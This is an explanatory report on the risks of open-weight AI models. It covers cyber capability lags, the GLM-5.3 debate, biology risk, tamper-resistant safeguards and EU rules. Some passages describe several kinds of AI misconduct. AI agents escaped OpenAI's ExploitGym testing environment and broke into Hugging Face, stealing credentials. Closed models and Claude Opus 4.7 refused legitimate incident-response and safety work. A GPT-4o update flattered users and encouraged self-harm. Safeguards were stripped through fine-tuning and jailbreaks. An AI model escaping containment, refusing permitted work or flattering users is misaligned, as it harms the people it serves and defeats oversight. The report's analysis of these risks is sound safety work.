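5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose someone fears that fraudsters will use an open model to write convincing emails. Showing that the model can write one is only the first step in assessing the risk. The assessor must also find out how common such emails already are, how many of them spam filters and banks stop, whether the model makes fraud easier than existing chatbots do, and whether the filters could adapt.

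Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier research on several kinds of misuse against these steps and found the evidence thin. Many studies showed that a model could do something harmful, but not that it added to what people could already do. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the added risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues later counted almost 35,000 deepfake models, which supports the judgment about deepfakes. The judgment about software flaws is now out of date because it concerned much weaker models.

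Comparing an open model's abilities with those of closed models can be misleading, because the added risk depends on the help people can actually get. If a closed model is better at hacking but usually refuses to carry out attacks, a weaker open model that agrees can still add risk. Comparing each open model only with the previous one can miss cumulative risk, because ten releases that each add a small, acceptable amount could together add a large one.

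### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the capability lag in hacking. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, it found an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

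The first round of testing used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight called for about ten years of experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

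The researchers also let the models attack simulated computer networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

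AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One full network run (100 million tokens) | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
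| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The task costs cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. All the figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. Low prices matter because an attacker can afford many more attempts at $1 than at $85.

The simulated networks were easier targets than well-protected real ones because nobody was defending them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also used fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. When a model stalled, the researchers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long job. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. They also could not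 predict when open models would match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed many models on one scale, using a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. GLM-5.2's cyber abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

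The British and American institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models.

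K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in. This ability is limited, but many small organisations have such networks.

K3 was much closer to the leading models on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges and Moonshot denies, K3 would have learned little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block most of Claude's answers about it. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

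Z.ai soon narrowed the gap by training GLM-5.3 directly for such tasks. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of the lag cover general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. These scores are uncertain enough that the likely range for K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5 (155 to 166).

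Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a general estimate, from October 2025, of about three months and a cyber estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
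| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. A test that nearly every model passes can't reveal much of a gap, and developers may have trained their models on questions from public tests.

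The gap between open and closed models can also be larger on long tasks than on short ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* cites results from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Moonshot's Kimi K2 of November 2025 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a person about an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost nine months older.

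The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows as closed developers release new models. AISI measured each open model's lag at its release, whereas Epoch AI's May figure is an average over several months.

GLM-5.3's estimated lag behind closed models varies with the benchmark used. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat every closed model in the comparison, so by that measure there was no lag. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although different testers' scores are not strictly comparable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, which suggests a lag of just under five months. Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts the lag at six to seven months.

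A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable summary for 2026. The cyber lag seems to have shortened between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag, but that estimate was based on different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders can use that model to find and fix weaknesses before an open model with the same ability appears.

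Suppose a new closed model can find a class of software flaws that older models missed, and defenders need five months to repair them. If an open model that can find the same flaws is released seven months after the closed one, defenders finish two months before its release. If the lag is four months, attackers can use the open model for one month before the repairs are complete. A two-week delay, like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, would halve that time.

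In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had access to the model and fixed 423 security bugs that month, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

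The five-month example assumes that all defenders start work on the day the closed model appears. In practice, only the organisations that Anthropic chose could use Mythos Preview at first. The example also treats repair as a single event, but fixes must be written and then installed, and writing them is often the quicker step. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a blog post from September 2026, argues that installing fixes is the main bottleneck. Power companies and hospitals may have to update machines in person, or a few at a time to avoid interruptions. A software maker could finish writing its fixes in one month, but some of its customers could remain exposed for years.

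Fixes can even help attackers for a while, because anyone who studies a published fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who have not installed it. This used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI found that an open model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar by October. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 built working attacks during that interval for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

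The danger can also begin before or after an open model catches up. Some attackers may get past a closed model's safeguards months earlier, while others may need time to learn how to use the open one. Defenders can measure the lag only once the open model has caught up, so they would be unwise to plan on having seven months when the next one might arrive in four.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

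An attack on the model hub Hugging Face shows why closed models are not automatically safe and why defenders sometimes need open ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion by a system of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, took control of a machine that processed it and collected login credentials. Over a weekend, they spread to several of the company's internal computing clusters.

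The company's AI monitoring detected the pattern. Staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. They found that the agents had reached some internal datasets, but saw no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads. When the company published its account, it was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data.

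Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack. It was a closed one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the agents had escaped from ExploitGym, an environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face's own account shows that the agents did get in, although The Decoder wrote that the company fended off the attack.

Staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. They first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. It was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left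 the company.

Hugging Face earns money from the popularity of open models, so this story serves its interests. But the company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other organisations to prepare for emergencies by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

The attack is good evidence against treating closed models as safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had never published their weights. The open model's only role was to help the defenders.

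The incident also shows why open models worry people. GLM-5.2 was useful because nobody outside Hugging Face could stop it from working with attack code, and a criminal would have had the same freedom. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could shut them down and change its tests. If a stranger had carried out the attack with an open model on private machines, Hugging Face might have had nobody to contact.

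Closed providers could solve part of the defenders' problem by approving incident responders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would help large companies with time to apply, but probably not a small business that discovers an attack on a Saturday night. Any business using the closed model would still have to send its credentials and the attacker's files to another company. Defenders can avoid sharing that data by running a model on their own machines, an advantage that better safeguards on closed models can't provide.

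### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 intensified the argument about attackers and defenders. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such strong cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier.

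Anthropic, another competitor, published a fuller case on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and found that both were strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, but not Mythos Preview. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests but did not work against Claude models with safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

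Outside testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is capable. According to Anthropic's report, CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. AsiaOne reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. These tests don't measure how many attackers use the model or how much damage they cause.

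The report renewed the dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants American companies to publish more open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026) notes that both have money at stake. In the same article, Elizabeth Seger, who warned in 2023 that some future models would be too risky to publish, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power.

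jyn.dev had made a similar warning earlier in September and later added a note agreeing with Anthropic, despite the company's financial motive. The post was mainly about GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version that runs on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000. It had no direct test results for that version and assumed that its hacking abilities were close to the full model's. The post opposes a ban on the weights, which it expects would simply reappear on file-sharing sites, and instead wants governments to pay for organisations to install fixes.

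Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, was more sceptical. In early autumn he argued that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same level of ability, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of greater harm. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

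Events in October tested that view. Researchers disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, and hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He decided that "fine" was the wrong word for the expensive and difficult changes ahead for the software industry, but he still thinks open models help keep attack and defence in balance.

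The October events do not show that open models caused a surge in harm. Cryptocurrency companies have suffered thefts for years, so Lambert does not treat the Binance theft as good evidence of a new danger. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack that GLM-5.3 built for Epoch AI, a hacker would still have to set up a malicious website and wait for people to visit it.

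In earlier cases, attackers clearly did use an open model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that relied on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to write its commands. Attackers use closed models too, and that November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Neither case shows how much harm the attackers would have done without AI. Sexual deepfakes remain the clearest example of large-scale harm from open models, because researchers can count the adapted models and often see what their makers intended.

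The evidence so far supports Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 has not caused an obvious catastrophe. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the weights have been public for just over three months, victims often discover break-ins late, and misuse of a downloaded model may leave no record. Anthropic's claim about increased ability is well supported, but the amount of additional harm is still unknown.

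The balance between attackers and defenders also varies by target. A company like Mozilla, with skilled staff, early access to closed models and automatic updates, may gain an advantage over attackers. A town council with old software and no security team may not gain one, even if it can use the same open model as its attackers. Open release helps defenders most when they have the people and money to act on what the model finds.

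### Why biology is different

The case for restricting open models may be strongest in biology, but direct evidence that AI helps people cause biological harm is limited. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only ordinary internet resources. AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

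The trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it is better evidence of marginal risk than a test of whether a model answers dangerous questions. It suggests that a lack of practical laboratory skill was an obstacle that a chatbot could not easily remove. But few people in either group completed all the tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice. The best open models are now much more capable than the models in the trial.

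More recent tests of open models mostly measure refusals and knowledge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and that the model refused none of the tasks that could serve both research and harm. Neither result shows that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

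The argument for caution depends on how slowly people can respond to an engineered virus. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers, but scientists must design and test a vaccine, factories must produce it, and health workers must give it to people one at a time. Amodei's estimate that this would take years is therefore plausible.

Preparation time therefore does much less good in biology. If an adequate defence takes three years, a seven-month lag would leave 29 months of exposure and a four-month lag would leave 32, so slowing open models by a few months would barely help. Governments can still take general precautions, such as improving disease monitoring and checking orders for dangerous genetic material, but they cannot count on completing an adequate defence between a closed release and an open one.

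For most cyber abilities, a delay and help for defenders may make publication reasonable. If tests showed that a model gave substantial practical help with a biological weapon, a delay of weeks or months would not be enough. The developer would need strong evidence that the ability was absent from the published weights, or that safeguards would keep people from using it.

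## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

If safeguards kept working after a developer published a model's weights, openness and safety would conflict much less. A hospital could run the model privately and a researcher could study it, while someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could not get it from the model. No developer can guarantee this yet, though some methods come much closer than others.

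### Safeguards around a model and safeguards inside it

Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running their own copy of a model can trivially turn such tools off. The tools still help people who want to use them. For example, Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images for a company running a larger model.

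Other safeguards are built into the weights. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which changes how a model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Earlier research describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. Further training can remove this wrapper. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

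### What SaferAI found in GLM-5.2

Some open models may refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. In SaferAI's 2026 tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology or offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

CAISI's verdict on GLM-5.2 was more mixed. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, but they did block some sensitive biological questions. They also seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards) better than those of the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested. CAISI added that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

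SaferAI's result reflects Z.ai's choices more than the limits of open models. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, and it published no safety framework for the model. Constant refusal is not ideal either. Opus 4.7 refused to help a safety organisation with legitimate work, much as other closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate an attack.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

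If a model never learns a dangerous subject, later training has no hidden knowledge to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They work at AISI and at EleutherAI, which has an interest in making open models safe to release.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for technical terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents then classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training.

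The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They tested them with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology closely related to weapons. Many of the original questions were easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

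O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, each a round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout and withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

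10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That difficulty might stop an amateur but probably not a government.

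A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker could therefore supply missing information by connecting such a model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with that search engine could look up the information without the model. Their reply is good for a single fact, but less so for a project that combines hundreds of papers. Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tested how much a large model's lack of knowledge about a subject limits what it can do with search.

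The method seems to work for specialised knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which require no rare facts. Hacking is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing it all would also make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws.

The results also may not apply to leading models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could not hold a conversation, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. OpenAI tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. Because OpenAI reduced the biology text rather than removing it, this doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, but it suggests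 that mild filtering may achieve little.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering training data is impractical for a model that already exists, because training it again would cost too much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to suppress a dangerous ability in a finished model so that further training cannot easily restore it.

In circuit breaking, the developer adjusts the model so that its internal calculations stay the same on harmless examples but become scrambled on harmful ones. A variant also disturbs those calculations during training to draw out hidden abilities and train against them.

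O'Brien and colleagues found that, before any tampering, both techniques worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models, even on harmless text unrelated to biology. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could accidentally remove the protection.

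Other tests have given similar results. Inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods, which try to erase a subject from a trained model, fail after just a few steps. The number depends on the method and the attack, but outside testers regularly get much lower figures than the inventors. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

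The likely reason is that these techniques suppress knowledge without removing it. A trained model doesn't store virology in one place that a developer can cut out, so later training can recover the knowledge.

Circuit breaking can still add to the protection that filtering provides. In the tests with biology abstracts, it stopped models from using dangerous information even when the answer was in the prompt. Models with both protections also resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. However, no combination remained effective when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text.

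O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models false biology by training them on research papers that Claude had rewritten with errors. This brought no clear benefit, and the filtered models often scored higher afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also denies the knowledge to people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training two leading models would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes a way to get both from one training run.

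A method called GRAM adds a small module of extra weights to each layer of the model for every risky subject. When the model reads a virology paper during training, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. But the training program updates the module more often than the general weights, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. Deleting the module then removes most of the model's ability in virology.

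The researchers first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, and could switch off topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus roughly 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The protection held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the model to recover the ability, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method regained it almost completely.

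A single training run with four GRAM modules gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. GRAM also works better than filtering when data is poorly labelled. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, GRAM isolated the risky subjects better because the relevant module still learned most from the unlabelled documents.

In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective as the models grew, compared with models of the same size trained on everything. But an attacker cares about absolute performance, and larger models still performed better on the removed subjects. A leading model without its virology module might therefore perform better on virology than a small model that had kept it.

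In his July statement, Dario Amodei cited this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could publish the weights without the risky modules and offer the complete model only to vetted users. This would benefit Anthropic commercially, since the most valuable version would stay closed, but it could also let developers publish models they would otherwise withhold.

It is too early to rely on GRAM. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which any useful assistant must do. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will. A model without a module could presumably still read a virology paper someone gave it, as the filtered models could.

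### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would defeat the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, and whether it would then be more dangerous than existing models.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million of computing time, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. Using the company's own training methods, they made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, giving the biology version access to a web browser.

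For comparison they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Mostly level or slightly better, clearly better on one |
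| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to biological capability, but not advance it significantly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

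This is a better basis for releasing an open model than counting refusals, because the conclusion doesn't depend on safeguards that users can remove. The comparison with other open models was also probably conservative. The researchers did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The estimate of absolute danger may be too low, though, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a later attacker might have better ones. Training gpt-oss on the missing documents might also restore some of the biological knowledge that was filtered out.

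The Centre for Future Generations criticises the approach as "based on a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight." The "moving target" criticism applies mainly to the comparison with existing models, which can miss cumulative risk. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High level is a fixed standard in principle, but the company wrote it, can change it and decided for itself that gpt-oss had not reached it. SecureBio helped with the tests but had no power to stop the release.

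Since OpenAI released gpt-oss, people have published hundreds of versions without its safeguards, as the company had expected. OpenAI's decision to release the weights depended on the model being too weak to cause severe harm, an argument developers won't be able to use as open models improve. A developer whose model reached the High capability threshold would have to keep it closed or find safeguards that survive the release of weights.

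### What no method can do yet

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, but they do not present filtering as a complete answer. They think someone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive. It is still unclear whether even that is possible, because some attacks that take thousands of steps may need only minutes and tens of dollars.

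Safeguards are also hard to test thoroughly. One that survives fine-tuning may still fail when the model is merged with another or compressed. No standard set of tests covers all these possibilities, and trying every combination would be impractical.

No one can reliably trace copies of released weights. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's behaviour or weights, but ordinary fine-tuning, merging or compression often makes the marks that researchers have tested undetectable. Other tools can infer which model another came from, but mapping these relationships across all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

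Researchers have also proposed ways to release models without providing a usable set of weights. For example, a developer could keep part of the model on its own computers, but constant communication with the user's computers slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help. Existing systems for this can handle tens of millions of weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

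Developers report little use of even the existing methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Z.ai.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it |
| --- | --- |
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
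| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Tracing copies and derivatives | None |

The figures suggest that safeguards are weak partly because developers have put too little effort into them. However, the figures date from October 2025, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and they may miss methods that developers used but didn't mention. Companies have little commercial reason to fund this research, because a lasting safeguard makes a model less useful to some customers and brings in no revenue from the rest.

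### How closed models compare

Safeguards on closed models can also be defeated. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards without access to the weights.

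But a closed developer can respond to problems found after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, whose weights were being downloaded over three million times a month by late 2025. This advantage depends on the developer noticing the problem and acting on it, and a careful attacker may go undetected for some time.

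Closed developers also have to keep their weights from being stolen. A thief would get the refusal training but not the filters, monitoring or account checks, and could tamper with the model as easily as someone who had downloaded open weights. The leak of the original LLaMA weights in 2023 showed how quickly a restricted model can become public. For most purposes, theft is a smaller risk than publication, because the attacker has to break in first and may then keep the model private.

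Methods that remove knowledge from the weights would therefore help closed developers too. If a company filtered dangerous virology out of its training data, a stolen copy of its model would contain little of that knowledge. GRAM would offer similar protection only if the company deleted the virology module or guarded it separately. A module kept for vetted customers could still be stolen.

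## Which developers present rules reach

No law yet requires developers to use safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are released. Present rules mostly require developers to document, test and report on their models, and usually apply only above a certain size. Lawmakers measure size by training computation, company revenue or data-centre power. Most people who adapt open models fall far below all of these limits.

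### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build from them. It calls a foundation model a general-purpose AI model. Whoever develops one and makes it available in the EU is its "provider", wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public hub counts as making a model available. Moonshot and Z.ai, both based in Beijing, therefore probably have duties under the Act.

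Under its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate text, speech, images or video, as EUbusiness reports. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

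- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information about the model to companies that build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

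The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model that used less computation.

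One ground for adding a model is that it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This test suits closed developers, whose customers have accounts, but works badly for open-weight models, because companies can download the weights without registering.

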